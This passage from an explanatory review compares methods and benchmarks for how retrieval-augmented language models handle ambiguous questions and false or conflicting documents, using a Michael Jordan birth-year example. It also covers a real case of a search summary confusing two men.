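2. An aggregator, which is a further model call, reads all the agents' responses and writes a combined answer with its reasons.
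3. Each agent receives the aggregator's output along with its own document, and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The aggregator combines the new responses. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no agent changes its answer, or until the agents have answered three times.

If rᵢ(t) is agent i's response in round t and s(t) is the aggregator's answer and explanation, then:

rᵢ(1) = agent(question, documentᵢ)

s(t) = aggregator(r₁(t), …, rₙ(t))

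rᵢ(t) = agent(question, documentᵢ, s(t − 1)), for t = 2 or 3

Having a separate agent read each document protects answers that few documents support. If nine pages covered the basketball player Michael Jordan and one covered the professor, the agent reading the professor's page would still report his birth year, 1956.

For the four documents in the Jordan example, the agents should begin with 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown". The aggregator then must recognise that 1963 and 1956 belong to different men and that 1998 is false. The stopping rule requires each agent to be consistent but doesn't require the agents to agree with each other, so the third agent can keep answering 1998 and leave the decision to the aggregator.

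Each agent sees only one document, so the aggregator can detect a contradiction between documents only if the agents mention the relevant facts. The aggregator's prompt contains a worked example with these same documents. Like the example in the plain prompt, it rejects the false year, 1998, only because another source gives 1963. The fourth agent mentions the 1982 college championship, which is the best evidence against 1998, but the sample answer describes this agent as providing nothing useful, so the example teaches the aggregator to ignore that evidence.

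With four documents, the method also needs 10 to 15 model calls per question, compared with one for a plain prompt. Each round takes five calls, and the process can't stop before the second round.

### Choosing the most reliable group

*Astute RAG* (2024) introduced a method that also needs no extra training. It aims to protect RAG from poor search results without losing the benefit of good ones. The model first writes notes on the question using only what it learned in training. It then groups these notes and the retrieved documents, separating texts that conflict and removing irrelevant material. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and selects the most reliable one, using criteria such as the information's source, how often it appears, and the model's confidence.

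Choosing one group suits a question with one right answer. If the user asked only about the basketball player, the model would have one group for 1963 and another for 1998, and choosing the better group would remove the error. But the original question also produces a group for 1956, and choosing the 1963 group would remove that valid answer along with the false one.

Wang and colleagues compared both methods with a plain prompt containing all the documents. They scored the answers by strict exact match on the three benchmarks described earlier, of which only FaithEval has a single right answer to every question.

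| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Plain prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
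| | Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

Astute RAG beat the plain prompt by 6 to 13 points on FaithEval but did worse on AmbigDocs with every model. This pattern would be expected from a method that keeps only one group of documents. However, Wang and colleagues' prompt for the last step included the instruction to "select all accurate and well-supported answers", so the model could return several. It may have lost valid answers while grouping the documents, or tended to give a single answer despite the instruction.

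The answer format may also have affected the scores, especially GPT-4o-mini's very low ones. With the other two methods, the model had to give a list headed "All Correct Answers". With Astute RAG, it had to propose an answer for every group, and the prompt ended with just "Answer:". The scoring could have penalized a false answer that the model had proposed and then rejected.

MADAM-RAG scored highest in all nine comparisons. Its lead over the plain prompt was 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs. With Llama, the RAMDocs lead is 9 questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

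### How much does the debate add?

Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to test which parts of MADAM-RAG helped. They varied the number of rounds, and they also removed the aggregator and joined the agents' answers together instead.

On RAMDocs, the agents' joined answers had an F1 of 59.8 after one round. Three rounds of debate raised this by 3.6 points, while adding the aggregator raised it by 8.8 points, to 68.6, after a single round, before any agent had seen the others' answers. With the aggregator, two more rounds raised precision only from 67.4% to 68.6%, and recall tended to fall slightly. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining the agents' separate answers rather than from having the agents revise them.

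Debate helped more on FaithEval, where three rounds raised accuracy by 21.1 points without the aggregator and by 5.3 points with it. One likely reason is that these questions have only one right answer, so agents can converge on it without dropping other valid answers.

The paper is inconsistent about how much the aggregator adds to accuracy. The introduction reports a gain of 19 points on FaithEval. A later passage reports a rise from 30.0% to 37.8% after one round and seems to attribute it to RAMDocs. If that is right, further debate lowered the score to the final 34.4%. The 37.8% more likely belongs to FaithEval, because it is exactly 5.3 points below the final score of 43.1%, but the gain would still be 7.8 points rather than 19.

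### When the falsehood has more support

Having the agents read separately should help most when one valid answer has more supporting documents than another. In the test of uneven support described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the scores of Astute RAG and the plain prompt both fell as the imbalance grew, while MADAM-RAG's score was steadier.

A second test used 200 RAMDocs questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document. The researchers then added one, two or three documents that supported the same false answer, which they made by swapping entities. Scores for the plain prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy, but it scored highest at every level of misinformation.

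With one false document, all three answers have equal support. With three false documents, the false answer appears in three of the five documents, and each valid answer appears in one. In the Jordan example, three pages would give 1998, one would give 1963 and one would give 1956. A model that follows the majority will accept 1998, so rejecting it requires something other than counting documents.

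The clues discussed earlier could help a model identify the false answer. An entity swap can leave details in the document that contradict the false answer, such as the 1982 championship, and the model may have learned the right answer in training. But the prompts in these experiments include only the documents' text, without publishers or dates, so the model has little basis for judging the sources.

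Without any of these clues, a careful reader has no good reason to prefer the single true document to the three false ones. The best response would be to report that the sources disagree, but strict exact match would mark that as wrong. Part of the 46% fall may therefore reflect reasonable use of the evidence. The researchers didn't report how many questions contained enough information to identify the false answer, so it isn't clear how high a perfect reasoner could score.

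### Is it enough to read the documents separately?

Two studies from 2026 examined ways to handle several documents with less computation. *To Isolate or to Score?* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested whether weak models gain from rating documents or just from reading them one at a time. It used five openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

In the plain condition, a model received all the documents in one prompt. In the full method, three agents rated each document, and the model answered from each of the highest-rated ones separately. The method then chose the answer with the highest total rating. A version that used less compute skipped the ratings, chose documents at random and took a simple vote. The table gives exact-match scores for the two models that gained most.

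| Model | Benchmark | One prompt | Separate reading, random documents | Separate reading, rated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CONFLICTS | 13.9% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 29.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | CONFLICTS | 18.1% | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 67.6% | 71.5% | 73.7% |

For Llama, the whole gain came from reading the documents separately, and the ratings added nothing. But for Mistral on CONFLICTS, the ratings added another 19 points. Stronger models gained little or nothing from separate reading. On CONFLICTS, Qwen3-8B fell from 60.8% to 58.6%, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 61.2% to 62.0%.

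Lee, Park and Lim conclude that putting many documents in one prompt confuses weak models, but the starting scores they report on CONFLICTS are surprisingly low. Their percentages all fit a sample of 237 questions, which is also the number of CONFLICTS questions with a single annotated answer. Lee, Eo and colleagues used those 237 questions in their November 2026 study, where the same version of Mistral scored 47.3% on exact match with five documents in one prompt. Under looser matching, its score rose from 56.1% with three documents to 69.2% with ten, so the extra documents seem to have helped.

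Differences in the prompts and scoring may explain part of the gap. The June study's exact match ignored only case and spacing, so an added full stop could get a correct answer marked wrong. Prompts with a single document may also have produced shorter answers that matched more easily. Lee, Park and Lim argue against this explanation because Llama's word-level F1 also rose, from 0.256 to 0.560. But F1 also penalises extra words, so shorter answers could explain some of that rise too.

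The June results are also of little use for judging how the method handles ambiguous questions, because it returns only one answer. In the Jordan example, each year would get one vote, and the model would have to discard at least one valid answer. A model that reads documents separately can also miss evidence spread across them. On 100 questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several texts, reading random documents separately lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 14% to 12%. Rejecting 1998 can similarly require combining two documents, one with the birth year and the other with the championship.

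### Rating the documents first

Lee, Eo and colleagues kept all the selected documents in one prompt and asked how much computation to spend on choosing them. Their simplest scheme, which had a small effect on RAMDocs as noted earlier, gave each document one relevance rating. They compared it with schemes that needed more computation, using the same questions, documents and answer prompt. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy when only three documents fit in the prompt.

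| Scheme | Model calls for N documents | CONFLICTS | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three documents, no ratings | 1 | 56.1% | 16.4% |
| One relevance rating per document | N + 1 | 63.7% | 19.2% |
| Average of three quality ratings per document | 3N + 1 | 64.1% | 18.4% |
| Ratings for relevance, consistency and conflict | 2N + 2 | 65.8% | 18.6% |
| Majority vote over three answers, no ratings | 3 | 56.1% | 16.4% |

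No scheme that used more compute was reliably better than a single relevance rating. Repeating the ratings mostly selected the same documents, and voting over several answers didn't help because every answer came from the same text. Compared with no ratings, a single relevance rating raised the five models' average score on every benchmark, but it didn't raise every model's score. With five documents in the prompt, it lowered Mistral's score on CONFLICTS from 65.8% to 63.7%.

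Only the scheme with three kinds of rating checked whether each document agreed with the others. It rewarded majority support and recent information. On RAMDocs, it reduced the average number of misinformation documents among the five selected only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.48. Rewarding majority support can't be expected to help when the false answer has the most support.

A controlled test suggests that false documents are also much more harmful than irrelevant ones. Each of 500 TriviaQA questions came with up to five real passages and five distracting ones. Without relevance ratings, Mistral answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when the distracting passages came from other questions, but only 41.6% when they supported plausible wrong answers. Adding one relevance rating per document raised these scores to 78.2% and 47.8%, so the gap stayed at about 30 percentage points.

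Neither 2026 study tested debate, in which models revise their answers after seeing what others have said. Lee, Park and Lim left out MADAM-RAG because it compares answers instead of rating documents and its published results came from much larger models. Lee, Eo and colleagues also left out complete debate systems. The results show that some elaborate rating schemes are unnecessary, but they don't show that a relevance rating can replace MADAM-RAG.

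### Looking for patterns of contradiction

ARCHIVE, the detector that Lee and colleagues published with the QUIREQA benchmark, uses contradictions between possible answers to decide whether a question is ambiguous. A small classifier first picks out questions with visibly faulty wording. The remaining questions go through three steps:

1. A language model suggests possible answers in five separate attempts. ARCHIVE keeps up to ten different answers, written as short statements, and fills any empty places with copies. More frequent answers get more copies.
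2. A natural language inference model compares every ordered pair of statements. It estimates the probabilities that one statement entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither.
3. A trained classifier receives these probabilities as a ten-by-ten grid, along with a numerical representation of the question, and predicts whether the question is ambiguous.

If a question has two readings, many answers to one contradict many answers to the other, so contradictions spread across the grid. A single false answer contradicts all the others, so the contradictions fall in one row and one column. During training, the researchers replaced one copy with an invented false answer and penalised the classifier if its prediction changed. This raised the average F1 across QUIREQA's four classes from 83.5 to 85.6 out of 100.

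The Jordan example shows what the grid can and can't reveal. Suppose each statement contains only the name and a year, and the inference model recognises every contradiction. Six possible sets of ten answers would then produce these patterns:

| Answers in the grid | Contradicting ordered pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nine 1963, one 1998 | 18 | One row and one column |
| Nine 1963, one 1956 | 18 | One row and one column |
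| Five 1963, five 1998 | 50 | Spread across the grid |
| Five 1963, five 1956 | 50 | Spread across the grid |
| Five 1963, four 1956, one 1998 | 58 | Spread, plus a full row and column for 1998 |
| Five 1963, four 1998, one 1956 | 58 | Spread, plus a full row and column for 1956 |

The pattern depends on how often an answer appears, not on whether it is true. With two valid readings and one rare false answer, the grid would correctly indicate ambiguity, and the isolated row would contain the false year, 1998. But if the false year appeared five times and the professor's year only once, the false year would look like a second reading, and the same rule would reject the professor's year, 1956. Rejecting answers with the grid would therefore have the same weakness as counting documents.

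If each statement identified the person it describes, the professor's birth year would no longer contradict the player's, and the only contradictions left would be between 1963 and 1998. This would separate the ambiguity from the error, but it wouldn't show which of the player's two years is false. It would also remove the contradictions that ARCHIVE needs to detect ambiguity.

ARCHIVE only labels the question and does not identify the false answer. On factual questions without documents, the version with Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 61.3 for ambiguous questions, against 50.9 for the best competing method, and 85.7 for unambiguous ones, against 72.4. Much of its performance comes from the wording of the question. In a test on all of QUIREQA's question types, removing the grid lowered the average F1 only from 85.6 to 80.7.

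The inference model can also miss a contradiction if recognising it requires knowledge of the people or places involved. When the researchers supplied documents, they chose relevant Wikipedia passages, so the results don't show how ARCHIVE would handle search results that contain errors.

### Choosing a source by the type of conflict

*ConflictRAG* also compares texts in pairs, but it uses the result to decide how to answer. A small classifier checks each pair of documents and sends uncertain cases to a language model. The classifier alone handles 73% of the pairs, which reduces the cost of detection by 62%.

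For a factual conflict, the system rates each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and prefers the source with the best combined rating. It gives more weight to the criteria on which the sources differ most. On 200 factual conflicts that people had checked, this method chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model that chose directly and 53.4% for random choice. For a conflict over time, the system prefers the newest source, and for a conflict of opinion, it presents all the views.

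The full ConflictRAG system answered 65.8% of AmbigQA questions correctly, according to a GPT-4o judge. The strongest competitor, a single prompt to find and resolve conflicts, scored 60.5%, and standard RAG scored 46.8%. On two other benchmarks, ConflictRAG led the same competitor by 5.8 and 6.1 points. Part of the lead may come from the format of its answers, because removing their notes about conflicts lowered the scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

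ConflictRAG has no conflict type for ambiguity, despite its gains on AmbigQA. If it treated 1963 and 1956 as a factual conflict, it would look for the more credible source and probably drop a valid answer. If it treated them as opinions, it would keep both but present two facts as competing views. Its consistency rating can also favour a false answer that most documents share, as the paper acknowledges. Removing that rating reduced the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1%, so a system designed to resist copied errors could leave it out with little loss of accuracy.

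### Training a model to reason about conflicts

The methods above leave the answering model unchanged. Mishra and colleagues instead trained the four models described earlier. Before answering, these models write a trace, which is their assessment of the documents and the conflict type.

The training made the models much better at refusing when the documents couldn't support an answer. Across all four models and three prompts, the F1 for refusals (on a scale from 0 to 1) was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 afterwards. The researchers also trained two of the models on nearly the same examples without the traces. With the shortest prompt, these versions did worse on every measure, although their outputs were only about a tenth as long.

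The training didn't consistently help models find the right answer when there was only one. The share of responses that gave that answer rose in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, about as many as chance would produce. With the shortest prompt, Mistral-7B's share fell from 0.700 to 0.627.

These results are weak evidence about rejecting false documents, because only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples and 37 of the 736 test examples involved misinformation. Like CONFLICTS, the trace allows only one conflict type per question, but the Jordan documents need more than one.

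## Do results with planted falsehoods carry over to real ones?

Results with planted falsehoods carry over in part to real ones. On health questions, false pages written by people misled models about as badly as true pages that researchers had altered. But no one appears to have tested the central task in RAMDocs, giving several valid answers while leaving out a false one, with naturally occurring falsehoods. RAMDocs creates its false documents by swapping entities, and Khatri and colleagues planted their own wrong answers because CONFLICTS has only five natural cases of misinformation.

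### What an entity swap leaves out

An entity swap changes only one fact, so scoring can check for the specific wrong answer it introduces. A model that gives 1998 as Michael Jordan's birth year almost certainly got it from the altered page. The swap tests whether a model accepts a simple false statement, often one that another page directly contradicts.

Falsehoods on the web can take other forms:

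| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Selective framing | A page describes only Jordan's worst games, all accurately, to suggest that he was a poor player |
| Repeated copying | Ten websites give 1998 because they all copied the same page |
| Invented source | A page supports 1998 by citing a birth certificate that doesn't exist |
| Half-truth | A page says that Jordan retired in 1993 but not that he returned in 1995 |
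| Error spread over several statements | One sentence says that Jordan turned 18 during an Olympic year, and another says that the Games were in Rio de Janeiro |

The last page doesn't give a birth year, but it implies 1998 because Rio hosted the Olympics in 2016. A scorer that searches for "1998" would find nothing, and a model could miss the contradiction with 1963.

Swapped pages can also be easier to catch than real deception. The false page about Jordan conflicts with his 1982 college championship, but a determined forger could change that date too. Other swaps are unreasonably hard to catch. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing *Titanic*'s worldwide earnings with another number, which would probably fool a person as well.

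### Contradictions that need several steps

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) tests contradictions that a reader has to infer, using 1,080 pairs of short texts that contradict each other. The researchers took groups of connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model alter some of them. Another model turned the original and altered facts into prose, and people removed trivial or incoherent conflicts.

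In a single-step conflict, one text directly contradicts the other. For example, one says that the territory of Hastings, New Brunswick, overlaps Albert County, and the other says that it doesn't. In a multi-step conflict, the reader has to combine statements. For example, one text says that Moscow contains the district of Staroye Kryukovo, and the other says that Moscow borders Odintsovo, which contains the district. These conflict only if the reader infers that neighbouring places don't overlap.

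The researchers asked five models whether each pair conflicted and which sentences were responsible. These are the results for pairs with exactly one conflict:

| Model | Detected, single-step | Detected, multi-step | Located, single-step | Located, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.7% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8% | 41.0% | 48.1% | 33.7% |
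| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 70.7% | 78.9% | 54.7% |
| o1 | 87.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |
| Average | 70.9% | 46.1% | 63.0% | 32.7% |

Every model did worse on multi-step conflicts. OpenAI's o1 fell the furthest, from the best detection score to the second worst, and it often reported no conflict when the case was ambiguous. Llama's scores are probably too favourable, because it gave no response in 47.4% of runs and the figures seem to cover only the rest.

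Pairs with more conflicts were easier to detect but harder to analyse. With four multi-step conflicts, average detection rose to 69.2%, but the models located all four in only 15.3% of cases. A model may therefore detect that a page is unreliable without being able to identify which statements to reject.

MAGIC can't measure false alarms because every pair of texts contains a conflict. A model that always reported one would score 100% on detection, and o1, which reports conflicts less readily, might do better on texts that agree. In a small pilot, people detected 92.5% of MAGIC's conflicts and located 83.3%, so most of the contradictions seem fair to test models on. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

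The same study also roughly compares real and planted conflicts. On average, the five models detected 69.9% of 103 real conflicts from WikiContradict and 74.7% of 168 planted ones from another benchmark, ECON. About three quarters of the examples in each set had one single-step conflict. The averages are close, but Claude 3.5 Haiku detected 83.3% of the planted conflicts and only 61.2% of the real ones, so a model's score on planted conflicts doesn't reliably predict its score on real ones.

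### Political claims and Reddit discussions

Zeng and colleagues built RAGuard to test models on misleading text that people had written for other people to read. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The researchers simplified the ratings to true or false and left out the half-true claims. They searched Reddit for each claim and collected 16,331 documents.

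GPT-4 judged each claim using one document at a time. A document counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and unrelated if it found no evidence either way. By this method, 16.4% of the documents were supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% unrelated.

The table shows how often eight models gave the right verdict. In the two middle columns, a search tool chose the documents from the whole collection. In the last column, the researchers supplied only documents labelled misleading.

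| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
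| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Every model did worse with documents than without them, even though the prompt warned that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong. With only misleading documents, every model scored below 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

Part of the fall in the last column comes from the benchmark's design, because a document was labelled misleading only if it misled GPT-4. The results with ordinary retrieval are better evidence of what a search system would do. Average accuracy fell from 65.0% without documents to 60.4% with five retrieved ones, compared with 36.5% with only misleading documents. For 44.8% of the claims, at least one of the five retrieved documents was misleading.

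A document labeled "misleading" also isn't necessarily false. In one example, the claim is about job growth in the 2000s, and the document accurately reports weaker growth in 2024. Both can be true because they describe different periods, so the model's mistake is closer to missing an ambiguity than to accepting a false statement. In another example, models treated a Reddit user's question, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as evidence that taxes had risen. Entity swaps don't test for either kind of mistake.

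Zeng and colleagues also tested four people on 64 claims, first without documents and then with one document each. The two with little political knowledge became more accurate, while the two experts stayed about as accurate. The models became less accurate on the same claims. This suggests that people handled the documents better than the models did, but the sample is tiny, and 36 of the documents were supporting while only 20 were misleading.

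Corrective RAG, an existing defence, also did badly. It rates the retrieved documents and searches the web when their ratings are low. Llama 2 scored 37.2% with this method and 50.6% without documents. Zeng and colleagues didn't report a score for Llama 2 with the same documents and a plain prompt, so the method may still have been better than no defence.

RAGuard tests fact-checking, which is a different task from answering an ambiguous question. Only one of two verdicts is correct for each claim, so a model can often be right from memory or by luck. All eight models would have scored higher by ignoring every document. On RAMDocs, that strategy would fail on almost every question, because models can rarely produce all the valid answers from memory. RAGuard shows that real discussions can mislead models, but it doesn't test whether a model can reject a misleading page and still use the others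 to find several valid answers.

### Real and manufactured health misinformation

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, compared real and manufactured falsehoods on the same questions. They took their questions from the health misinformation tasks at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. The 2020 task supplied 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments, and the 2021 task supplied 27 about other treatments, such as "Will taking zinc supplements improve pregnancy?" The correct answer to each is either that the treatment works or that it doesn't.

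Human assessors had already labelled web pages for these questions as helpful or harmful. Amirshahi and colleagues added false documents that two of them had helped create with language models for an earlier study. Some were helpful pages with their factual claims inverted, the closest match to an entity swap. Others were new texts written to support a specified wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the right answer to a neutrally worded question after reading one document.

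| Document | General health, 2021 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful page written by people | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| False text written to order | 4.4% | 19.2% |

The inverted pages were a reasonable substitute for real misinformation. They did slightly more damage than the human-written pages with five of the six models on the general health questions, but less with all six on the COVID-19 questions. The comparison isn't exact, because questions with more documents were given more weight and the number of documents differed between the categories.

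False text written on request was far more damaging. After reading it, no model answered more than 4.4% of the general questions correctly, and GPT-5 scored 2.6%. Benchmarks that only alter existing pages may therefore underestimate the harm someone could do by using a language model to write a persuasive false page.

The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than misinformation about other treatments. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more carefully on that topic, but they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, results on a famous subject could make a model look safer than it is on obscure ones.

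Adding a helpful document only partly restored accuracy. When the user's wording already leaned towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time with no documents, but only 1.7% of the time with one purpose-written false text. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came first and 45.0% if it came second.

The balance of documents mattered much more when the researchers supplied ten passages. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, GPT-4.1 was right nearly 100% of the time. On the general questions, with two helpful passages and eight false ones written to order, it was right only 4.35% of the time, even with favourable wording. This agrees with the RAMDocs experiments in which adding false documents lowered accuracy. The larger group of passages always came first, but order had made little difference with two documents.

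In another test, a ranking program chose the ten passages, and on average more than nine of them came from the manufactured documents. GPT-4.1 then answered 13.0% of the general health questions correctly. Manufactured documents made up more than three quarters of the collection, so this result is not an estimate for ordinary web search.

The study has no questions with several valid answers. A model could do well on it by following the majority of good documents, but that strategy can miss a valid answer that only one document supports.

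### A mistaken identity in Google's search results

A case from December 2025 shows that merging two people can do serious harm. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), Google's AI-generated search summary mixed the Canadian musician's biography with that of another man with the same last name and falsely presented MacIsaac as a sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled his concert after its leaders read the false information, and later apologised to him.

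A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that search summaries change often and that the company uses errors, including cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", to improve its systems. MacIsaac told the Lethbridge Herald (2025) that Google had apologised. He sued the company for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case in July, as Powless (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

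MacIsaac said the false content came from articles about the other man. If those articles were accurate, a system that only looked for false pages would not have prevented the summary's mistake. It would have needed to check which man each page described.

The failure resembles a merged answer in AmbigDocs, but AmbigDocs questions use a name that all the entities share, while the two men shared only a last name. A search for "Ashley MacIsaac" had a clear meaning, so the articles about the other man should have counted as noise.

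*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google disputes a ruling over AI Overviews, its search summaries, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. A false summary alone doesn't show whether the system repeated a false page or combined accurate pages incorrectly, so the Munich case is weaker evidence about either failure than the MacIsaac case is about mistaken identity.

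### Which findings have support from real text?

The best-supported finding is that false or misleading documents can make a model abandon a correct answer it would otherwise have given. It holds for human-written health pages and, less strongly, for Reddit discussions. There is also some evidence that contradictions are harder to handle when a reader has to infer them. MAGIC shows this with artificial texts, and Hou and colleagues found the same pattern with real contradictions from Wikipedia.

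The MacIsaac case confirms that a deployed system can merge two people, but a single incident doesn't show how often this happens. AmbigDocs's rate of about one merged answer in five came from older models and carefully matched passages, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in current search products.

The evidence is weakest for questions that combine ambiguity with misinformation. RAGuard and the health study use natural falsehoods but have one right answer per question, while RAMDocs has questions with several valid answers but uses planted falsehoods. None of these studies tested MADAM-RAG on natural misinformation, so its advantage over a plain prompt may not carry over to pages that mislead by omission or support a false claim with invented evidence.
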